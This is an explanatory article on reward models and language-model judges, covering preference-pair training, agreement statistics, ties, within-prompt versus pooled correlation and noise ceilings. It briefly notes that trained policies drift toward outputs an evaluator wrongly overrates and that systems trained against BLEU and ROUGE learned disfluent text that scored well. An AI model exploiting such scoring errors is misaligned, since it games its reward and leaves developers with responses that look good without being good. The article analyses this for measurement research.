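# How well reward models stand in for human preference: agreement with human raters, comparison with language-model judges, and what it says about training

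## What is a reward model, and what does it replace?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response's quality. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it in place of human raters. Most reward models are themselves language models with a small change to the output layer, and most of the responses they score come from other language models. Their best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022.

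Reward models replace people mostly because reinforcement learning requires an enormous number of rewards. A model produces an output and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead had people judge less than 1% of the system's interactions and used a trained model to supply the rest of the rewards.

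Human labels still cost far more than labels from a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and one label from a strong language model at under a cent. Scoring 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts would cost $300,000 at a dollar per score and $3,000 at a cent. Human labels are also slow. Lambert says a typical contract delivers them in weekly batches over six weeks, while a training run needs a reward for each response before it can take its next step.

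A developer can use the scores to evaluate systems, such as to check whether a new version beats the old one, or to train a system. Errors in the scores matter much more in training. A slightly wrong evaluator may do little harm if it is used only for a leaderboard, but in training, the policy (the model being trained) moves toward whatever earns a high score, including outputs the evaluator wrongly scores highly.

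### Preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a human rater preferred. Developers mostly ask raters to compare responses rather than score them, because people find comparing easier. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or marked them as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

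For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, its starting version and the post's own author. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers liked and its researchers did not, so this team trained its labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. About a quarter of such labels are therefore open to dispute, even among the people who set the task.

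Many projects ask raters for more than a choice between two responses. Raters may place a pair on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", though Lambert notes that it is common to discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In every case the label is relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong, only less so than the other.

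### From pairs to a score

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden strength *r*, its reward, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

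If A's reward is 1.0 higher than B's, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, since σ(1.0) = 0.73. A difference of 2.0 gives 88%, and a difference of zero gives 50%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap in Elo points between two players used to estimate how often one will beat the other.

Training searches for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair with chosen response *c* and rejected response *d*, the loss is

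$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_d)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1.0 lower, and the correction to the model is almost three times as strong in the second case. According to Lambert, developers usually build a reward model by adding one small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a number. Developers generally make only one pass over the pairs, since more passes lead to overfitting.

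The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the loss, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Because the two responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts, such as the score of a poem with that of an answer to a tax question.

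The formula also implies that the chance of rater error approaches zero as the gap in reward between two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic for human raters, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

### Other evaluators

The model just described is a scalar reward model. Researchers compare it with several other automatic evaluators, which differ in their training data and output.

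| Evaluator | Trained on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Preference pairs | One number per response |
| Generative reward model | Human or AI verdicts on responses | Written reasons, then a score or a choice |
| Prompted judge | General text and general assistant training, with none of the raters' labels | A rating or a choice, in the format the instruction asks for |
| Likelihood score | Text, by predicting the next token | The probability of the response |
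| Learned translation metric | Human quality scores for translations | One number per translation |

The paper *CDRRM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B among the scalar models and DeepSeek-GRM-27B among the generative ones. The training signal for a generative model need not come from people. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each sample response against written criteria, and the median score on each criterion becomes the target. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the reward model to reproduce those scores. They check only the output fields that a program can verify and do not supervise its written reasoning.

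A prompted judge gets no such training. A widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench instructs a general language model to act as an impartial judge, ignore the length and order of the two answers, give a brief explanation and finish with A, B or a tie. Many writers, including Lambert, use "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" interchangeably, but it is worth distinguishing models that were trained on the kind of judgment they have to make from those that were not.

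Likelihood scores take almost no extra computation, because every language model already computes them. They are a weak guide to quality because, as Stiennon and colleagues explain, the training objective behind them does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also rewards a model for imitating all the human text in the training set, including the bad.

Learned translation metrics come from an older field. CometKiwi, from 2022, takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts the quality score a human would give. It has 550 million parameters, making it much smaller than the language models that produce today's translations.

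### Where the reward enters

RLHF starts from a language model that already answers prompts tolerably, usually after supervised training on human-written examples. The policy begins as a copy of it. At each step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The quantity they maximised was

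$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the supervised model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drift. If the policy has made a response 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 1 and the response loses β points. This keeps some variety in the policy's output, and it holds the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. People take no part in this loop. Their judgments reach the policy only through *r*.

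Best-of-*n* sampling uses the same score without further training. The language model that writes the text, called the generator, produces *n* responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between them. If the developer then fine-tunes the generator on the top responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling, which Lambert says normally uses 10 to 30 responses per prompt.

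### From Atari to rubrics

The 2017 work applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. According to Lambert, researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarization with much larger models than before. Labelers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Some of this advantage came from length, and controlling for it lowered the feedback-trained models' scores by about five points.

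*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) then applied human comparisons to general instructions, turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to Lambert, the work used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Its three-stage recipe of supervised training, reward model training and reinforcement learning became standard.

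As of 2026, a reward model trained on human preferences is one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the tests. DeepSeek's R1 was trained at length on checkable problems, then went through a final mixed stage that also used preference reward models for general requests. AI models now do much of the preference labeling that people used to do. A newer technique, on-policy distillation, rewards the policy for each token to which a teacher model assigns a higher probability than the policy does.

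Where no program can check the answer, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward, a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here *s* is the score on criterion *c*ₖ and *w*ₖ is its weight. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, with criteria such as "exactly five artifacts" and "engaging language". If the first has weight 2 and the second weight 1, a response that meets the first fully and the second halfway earns 2.5. A model still has to assign those scores, so the question becomes whether it agrees with people on each criterion. Human data is often still involved too, because rubric methods often depend on reference answers or preference labels to produce the rubrics, as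 *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) points out. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic labels as the reverse.

### One job, two literatures

Scoring text automatically is much older than RLHF. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring the quality of generated text in line with human opinion, and that the two research communities barely read each other's work. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups trained translation and summarisation systems against BLEU and ROUGE, which count word overlap with a reference text. The systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Later metrics that measure meaning reduced the problem, but Stiennon and colleagues'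 comparison of their reward model with existing metrics included ROUGE and none of these later ones.

To measure how separate the two fields are, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cite, roughly 10,000 a year for each field, by keywords in the title and abstract. Less than 10% of each field's citations went to the other field. Reward-model papers cited their own field almost 40% of the time, and metrics papers cited theirs 15–20% of the time. The method is crude because "policy" and "reinforcement" both count as reward-model keywords, so many unrelated reinforcement-learning papers are included, which inflates the 40%. This would, if anything, also inflate the share of metrics papers' citations that go to reward-model work, so the low figure for those citations looks solid.

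Gehrmann ran two small experiments to try to show what is lost through the separation. The first tested CometKiwi on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the evaluator must pick the translation that humans rated higher. From English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German, it scored 68%, one point behind Aya Expanse 32B, the better of the two language models. It did badly on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77% respectively. The second experiment tested how well models judge whether a summary's content can be traced to the source article. A model trained on human answers to exactly that question had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted language model.

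These results are a good reason to test old metrics before building new evaluators. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the evaluators that did worse in both experiments were general language models working from a prompt, not scalar reward models.

Gehrmann does not want the metrics and reward-model fields to merge. A metric usually covers one narrow quality, while a reward model has to score nearly every kind of request and also reflects its developer's policies, such as when to refuse. Reward-model researchers can still draw on the metrics field's experience in checking evaluators against people. Translation researchers have done this in a yearly shared exercise since 2007. They test separately whether a metric ranks single outputs correctly and whether it ranks whole systems correctly, and a metric can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

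## How is agreement with human raters measured?

Researchers report an evaluator's agreement with human raters either as the share of its choices that match the raters' choices or as a correlation. They compute it within single prompts, over a whole dataset, or on the average scores of AI systems. The method used can reverse the conclusion, because an evaluator can have a correlation of 0.95 with its raters and still pick the worse response for every prompt.

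### Four statistics

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the evaluator picks the response the human preferred. Random guessing scores 50%, and even an excellent evaluator falls short of 100% because raters disagree with one another. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured pairwise accuracy on 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. They excluded pairs the user called a tie.

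The statistic gives a pair in which one response is slightly better the same weight as a pair in which one response is nonsense, and it gives the evaluator the same credit for a score gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 10. It also depends on how hard the pairs are, so 80% on one dataset can be a worse result than 75% on another.

When raters give scores instead of choices, researchers can compute a correlation. The most common is Pearson's:

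$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the human rating of response *i*, *m*ᵢ is the evaluator's score, and the bars mark averages. The result is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Pearson is unaffected by offset and scale, so an evaluator gets the same result if it rates everything 20 points too high or compresses all its scores into a tenth of the range. A few extreme values can also dominate the result. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one far-off point brings Pearson to 0.99, while Kendall's statistic for the same data is 0.82.

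Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks. It ignores the size of the gaps between responses, so any evaluator that gets the whole order right scores 1. Kendall's tau also uses only the order, but it counts pairs. A pair is concordant if the raters and the evaluator order it the same way, and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and no ties, tau is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), so a tau of 0.5 means that the evaluator orders 75% of pairs correctly. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties:

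$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

*T*ₕ counts the pairs tied only in the human ratings, and *T*ₘ counts the pairs tied only in the evaluator's scores. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both, so an evaluator gets no credit for giving the same score to two responses that human raters scored equally.

A correlation is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which coefficient was used. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared the scores that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the much larger GPT-5 gave to 480 responses. The correlation was 0.39 by Pearson, 0.45 by Spearman and 0.36 by Kendall.

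### Pooled, within-prompt and system-level agreement

Correlation pooled across prompts can be high even when an evaluator misorders the responses to every prompt. Suppose human raters give two responses to prompt A a 2 and a 3, and two responses to prompt B an 8 and a 9. An evaluator scores the same four responses 3, 2, 9 and 8. The Pearson correlation over all four is 0.95, but the evaluator scores the worse response higher for both prompts, so its pairwise accuracy within prompts is zero. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are lower, at 0.60 and 0.33, but still positive, because four of the six possible pairs compare a response to A with a response to B, and the evaluator orders all four correctly.

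Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, explains this kind of failure by splitting each score into two parts:

$$m_{x,i}=\mu_x+\varepsilon_{x,i}$$

The prompt mean μₓ is the average score of all responses to prompt *x*. The residual ε is how far response *i*'s score lies above or below that average. Human ratings split the same way. In the example, the raters and the evaluator have the same prompt means, 2.5 and 8.5, but their residuals, all 0.5 in size, have opposite signs.

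Choosing among responses to one prompt depends only on the residuals, because all the candidates share the same prompt mean. Adding 50 points to every candidate's score would not change the choice. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt also does not change the average update in reinforcement learning, but whether within-prompt agreement predicts the results of training has to be tested separately.

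A pooled correlation mixes the two parts. If *b*ₕ and *b*ₘ are the shares of the variance in the human ratings and in the evaluator's scores that lie between prompts, then

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{b_h b_m}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_h)(1-b_m)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

In the example, both shares are 36/37. The correlation is 1 between prompt means and −1 within prompts, so the overall correlation is 36/37 − 1/37, or 0.95.

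The pooled correlation can also understate how well an evaluator chooses between responses. An evaluator that scores the four responses 8, 9, 2 and 3 picks the better response both times, but its pooled correlation is −0.95. Scalar reward models produce scores that are not comparable across prompts, so a poor pooled correlation is no evidence that such a model would choose badly.

A metric's scores can correlate with human scores across a pooled set of translations even when the metric cannot distinguish better translations of a sentence from worse ones. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 metrics on English-to-German translations, including one designed to expose this problem. Its only input was the English sentence, so it gave every translation of that sentence the same score. It still ranked 13th, with a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.26 with the human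 scores, ahead of CometKiwi at 0.23 and BLEU at 0.15, because it could predict which sentences would be translated badly.

One remedy is to compute a correlation for each sentence and average the results, but this can exaggerate trivial differences when each sentence has only a few translations. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one small slip, that slip accounts for all the variation in that sentence and counts as much as a serious mistranslation elsewhere. Dilanni and Deutsch instead take the score differences between all translations of the same sentence, pool them across sentences, and compute a single Pearson correlation. When every prompt has the same number of responses, this is algebraically identical to the correlation of residuals that Landesberg uses.

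Researchers compare whole systems by their average scores over many prompts, which largely cancels random errors. Suppose system Y is better than system X by 0.1 points on every prompt, and the evaluator's error on the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single prompt, the evaluator scores Y higher only 52% of the time. Over 10,000 prompts, the error in the average shrinks to 0.02 points, and the evaluator ranks Y first almost every time. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so an evaluator that overrates long answers will still overrate a long-winded system, however many prompts it scores.

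Frick and colleagues measured system-level agreement on 20 language models in two ways. They computed Spearman and Kendall correlations between the evaluator's ranking of the models and the human ranking. They also built win-rate matrices, tables in which each cell gives the share of comparisons that the row's model wins against the column's model, and computed the Pearson correlation between each row of the evaluator's matrix and the same row of the human one. A matrix keeps information that a ranking omits, such as whether a model does unusually well against one particular rival. But Pearson correlation ignores differences in scale. If users prefer a model to three rivals 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, and the evaluator prefers it 52%, 56% and 58% of the time, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the evaluator only slightly prefers the model to each rival.

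### Landesberg's best-of-four study

Landesberg tested how much a pooled correlation can hide, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with different standing instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A prompted judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. The response with the highest score won, and a random draw settled ties. The main outcome was the share of the possible gain that the judge captured:

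$$\text{gain captured}=\frac{\bar q_{\text{judge}}-\bar q_{\text{random}}}{\bar q_{\text{best}}-\bar q_{\text{random}}}$$

where *q̄* is the average quality, according to the reference labels, of the responses that the judge picks, that a random draw picks, or that are actually best.

The pooled correlation was 0.47, which Landesberg thinks many teams would accept as good enough. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27. The judge captured 21% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval: 19% to 23%). It picked the best of the four responses 32% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. It gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

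Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. An otherwise identical judge that could not tell apart two responses to the same prompt would still have reached about 0.41.

If quality and error both follow normal distributions and there are no ties, the share of the possible gain captured equals the within-prompt correlation, *r*, whatever the number of candidates. This is because a response with a standardised score of *s* has an expected quality of *r* times *s*, so picking the top scorer achieves *r* times the best possible gain. Under these assumptions, the judge should have captured 27% of the gain rather than the 21% it did. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and departures from the normal model.

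The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of statistic, so an evaluator that has to choose between several good responses should be tested on several good responses. The dataset also contains a fifth, deliberately bad response to each prompt, which the main analysis leaves out. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the gain captured from 21% to 67%, although the judge was the same. Pairwise accuracy was inflated too, rising from 68% to 88% on the pairs without ties.

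None of these figures measures agreement with people. Landesberg took the reference labels from an existing dataset and does not say who produced them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe the same prompts and five response sources in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where the labels are quality scores from GPT-5. Sood, who reanalysed a public sample of the data, also reports that GPT-5 produced the labels. The data includes prompts from Chatbot Arena but not its users' votes.

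It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0, the setting that removes most randomness from a model's output. Landesberg and Narayan note that the same version of GPT-5 did not offer that setting, and their own judge was GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5 also did far better in another of Landesberg's tests, where it captured 80% of the gain on 40 prompts. So the 21% may describe how well GPT-4.1-nano predicts GPT-5's scores. If the judge was GPT-5, the figure describes how well GPT-5 agrees with its own earlier scores. The decomposition is arithmetic and holds in either case, but the study can't show how often a judge picks the response that people would prefer.

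Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled *r* | Within-prompt *r* | Pairs tied | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the pooled correlation for every judge. GPT-5.2's lead may be partly due to its being related to the model that produced the labels, if the labels here also came from GPT-5. The pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as the gain they captured, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The pooled correlation can therefore still be a fair guide to which judge is best when several score the same responses,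 but it is a bad guide to how good that judge is.

Two smaller tests in Landesberg's appendices examine how far the result extends. One used 512 mathematics prompts from the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, with 32 answers each. A program checked the answers, so the labels don't depend on any model's judgment. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between prompts, which left less room for differences between prompts to inflate the pooled correlation. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and the judge captured 30% of the gain. The other test drew four responses per prompt from a single model, which made it the closest to ordinary best-of-*n* sampling. The pooled correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, captured only 2% of the gain. Because the test had 24 prompts, the 2% figure could easily be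 due to chance.

Agreement on the same responses is much higher when whole systems are compared. Landesberg and Narayan averaged GPT-4.1-nano's raw scores for each of the five systems, using between 500 and 5,000 prompts, and the averages put 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5's labels did. The deliberately bad system is in four of the ten pairs, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. The averages were also poor as absolute measurements. In 50 repetitions, their 95% confidence intervals never contained the average of GPT-5's labels.

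Rescaling the judge's scores to match a small set of labels corrected most of that error. It cannot improve the choice among responses, because the same response still scores highest when the order of the scores is preserved. When Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores this way, their pooled correlations rose by 23% on average and the gain they captured fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### What ties cost

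If an evaluator gives two responses the same score, a developer who has to pick one must toss a coin. It therefore makes sense to count a tie as half right. With a tie rate of *t* and an accuracy of *a* on the remaining pairs, the effective accuracy is

$$(1-t)\,a+\tfrac{1}{2}\,t$$

An evaluator that ties on 60% of pairs and is right on 75% of the rest has an effective accuracy of 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 60%, if each tie counts as half correct. An evaluator that never ties and is right 65% of the time is the better choice, even though a leaderboard that leaves out ties would score it ten points lower.

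Ties affect prompted judges much more than scalar reward models, whose continuous output seldom produces an exact tie. Prompted judges tend to reuse a few numbers. In the data Sood analysed, 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 85 out of 100. This clustering of scores seems to matter more than the number of values on the scale. In a simulation by Landesberg, cutting a continuous scale down to 20 values only reduced the gain captured from 58% to 55%.

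Leaving out ties can also make a judge look better at telling responses apart than it is. In Sood's comparison of 49 pairs of responses to the same prompts, the judge tied on 47% of the pairs and was right on 85% of the rest. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring them. But 18 of the 26 pairs that weren't ties included a deliberately bad response. The judge was right on all 18 of those and on four of the other eight.

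One way to avoid ties is to show the judge both responses and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs and compared the results with those implied by scoring each response separately. Ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, effective accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, and the gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. Most of the improvement came from pairs that were tied under separate scoring. The reference labels favoured one response in 3,662 of these pairs. The pairwise judge picked a response in 98% of those and was right 78.5% of the time.

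A stricter test favored scoring each response separately over pairwise judging. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four candidates and measured how good the overall winner was. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the gain this way over 100 prompts, against 26% when it scored each response separately. GPT-5 captured 69% over 40 prompts, against 80% for separate scores. These samples are small. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. The earlier jump from 21% to 61% is also hard to interpret because it is unclear which model produced the original scores. If they came from GPT-4.1-nano and the pairwise verdicts came from GPT-5, part of the jump reflects a stronger judge rather than the switch to pairwise comparison.

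### How translation researchers count ties

Translation researchers have also had to deal with ties in human ratings. In their yearly shared task, professional translators mark the errors in each translation, and the number and severity of the errors determine its score. In the 2022 English-to-German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

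Deutsch and colleagues showed that the treatment of ties could determine which metric ranked first. GEMBA-GPT-4, a prompted GPT-4 judge, gave equal scores to both items in 70% of these pairs. The same scores ranked it first of 18 metrics under tau-b but 15th under an older version of tau, which counts a metric's ties as errors.

Tau-b also had a loophole, because it is undefined for a sentence when the metric gives all the translations the same score, and the organisers left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by giving equal scores wherever the translations were hard to tell apart. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, which rarely gives equal scores. Rounding its scores into a few buckets raised its average correlation by a large margin.

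They proposed a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correct ties:

$$\text{acc}_{eq}=\frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

where *T*ₕₘ counts the pairs that are tied in both sets of scores. Suppose the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six ties. Tau-b hardly distinguishes them, at 0.78 and 0.77, while the new accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

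A metric with continuous scores would do badly on this measure simply because it almost never produces a tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold and picks the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. They pick the threshold on the test data itself, and it transfers poorly between datasets with very different numbers of ties. The resulting scale is also narrow. On the English–German data, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, and the best real metric scored 60.5%.

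Giving credit for ties suits a metric that has to describe quality, but it is less suitable for a reward model that only has to pick a response, since either of two equally good responses will do. For that use, Frick and colleagues' practice of dropping pairs that human raters tied is appropriate, as long as the evaluator's own ties count as half right.

Dilanni and Deutsch later found that the tie-calibrated accuracy has another weakness, which is that it is sensitive to many small errors. They built artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly, and compared their scores under each statistic. The metrics' accuracy had a correlation of 0.66 with how often the error occurred, but only 0.30 with how heavily the translators weighted it. For the correlation of pooled differences, the figures were 0.40 and 0.74. The correlation of pooled differences also passed a sanity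 check that the accuracy failed. When translators rated the 2023 English–German translations a second and third time, their new ratings ranked first and second among all the metrics by pooled differences, but fifth and eighth by accuracy. The main drawback of pooled differences, as with Pearson correlations generally, is that a single extreme score can distort the result.

Tie-calibrated accuracy is still used for single translations. *PEAR* (2026) follows the official 2024 setup, which uses it alongside soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems, a statistic that compares how confidently the metric and the raters separate each pair of systems. The paper also tests pairwise judging more cleanly than Landesberg does, though on trained metrics instead of prompted judges. Its metric takes two translations together and predicts the difference between their human scores, with values near zero meaning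 a tie. It agreed with the raters better than models with the same architecture and training data that scored one translation at a time.

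## What counts as a high correlation?

A correlation of 0.55 with human ratings may be close to the best possible or fairly poor, depending on how much the ratings vary by chance. Raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers, and no evaluator can predict the random part of a rating. The highest agreement any evaluator could reach with a given set of ratings is called the noise ceiling, and a correlation is hard to interpret without comparing it to that ceiling.

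### The noise ceiling

Suppose that each rating is a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average rating the response would get from an unlimited pool of raters, and the errors are independent from one rater to the next. The reliability of the ratings, written ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. It equals the correlation between two raters who score the same responses. An evaluator's observed correlation is its correlation with the true scores, shrunk by the square root of the reliability:

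$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

Noise in human ratings lowers the correlation an evaluator can reach with them, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If a single rater's reliability is 0.36, even an evaluator that gave every item its true score would correlate with that rater at only 0.60. An evaluator that correlated with the same rater at 0.45 would have a correlation of 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, with the true scores.

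Averaging several raters cancels part of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Raters per response | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling | Observed *r* if true *r* is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Two papers could report correlations of 0.45 and 0.72 for equally good evaluators because one used a single rating per response and the other used twenty-five.

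Rater reliability has to be computed the same way as the correlation it is compared with, either within prompts or across the whole dataset. Differences between prompts can inflate the agreement between two raters just as they inflate an evaluator's pooled correlation, so a ceiling computed over a whole dataset is usually too high for agreement within prompts.

The formula also treats all disagreement as noise. Some disagreement reflects differences in taste, which an evaluator could predict if it were given the rater's identity, allowing it to exceed the ceiling. A bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, counts as part of the true score, so an evaluator that reaches the ceiling may still reproduce the raters' mistakes.

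### Agreeing with people more than people agree

The same arithmetic applies to preference pairs. Suppose each rater agrees with the majority of a large pool of people on 80% of pairs. Two raters agree with each other when both side with the majority or both go against it, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. A perfect predictor of the majority choice agrees with each rater on 80% of pairs, 12 points more than two raters agree with each other, though it uses no information beyond the consensus.

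The earlier example can also be expressed in correlations. If A and B win equally often, and a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, two raters who agree on 68% of pairs have a correlation of 0.36, and the perfect predictor has a correlation of 0.60 with each of them.

Under this model, an evaluator agrees with raters more often than raters agree with each other if and only if it predicts the majority better than a single rater does. This is a modest standard, because the majority vote of three such raters would match the wider majority 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one rater.

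If two raters agree on a share *a* of pairs, the noise ceiling for agreement with one rater is at most

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling reaches this value only if all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They still agree on 68%, but a perfect predictor also matches a rater on only 68%. The true ceiling lies between *a* and the formula's value.

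### How often people agree

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, an early preference dataset, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, which puts the ceiling at 84% or lower. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed. Papers such as *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) still cite that result as grounds for replacing human raters.

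In recent papers, how often people agree with each other varies widely with the question. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, annotators chose between two responses or called a tie, and agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two people agreed only 56% of the time. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples and exactly two agreed on 53%, so two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. The paper calls this a high level of consistency because all three would agree on only 6% of samples if they guessed at random, but that is a very low standard.

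Annotators agree more when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators judged whether a response committed a specific violation from a rubric, and two of them agreed in 88.9% of 90 comparisons.

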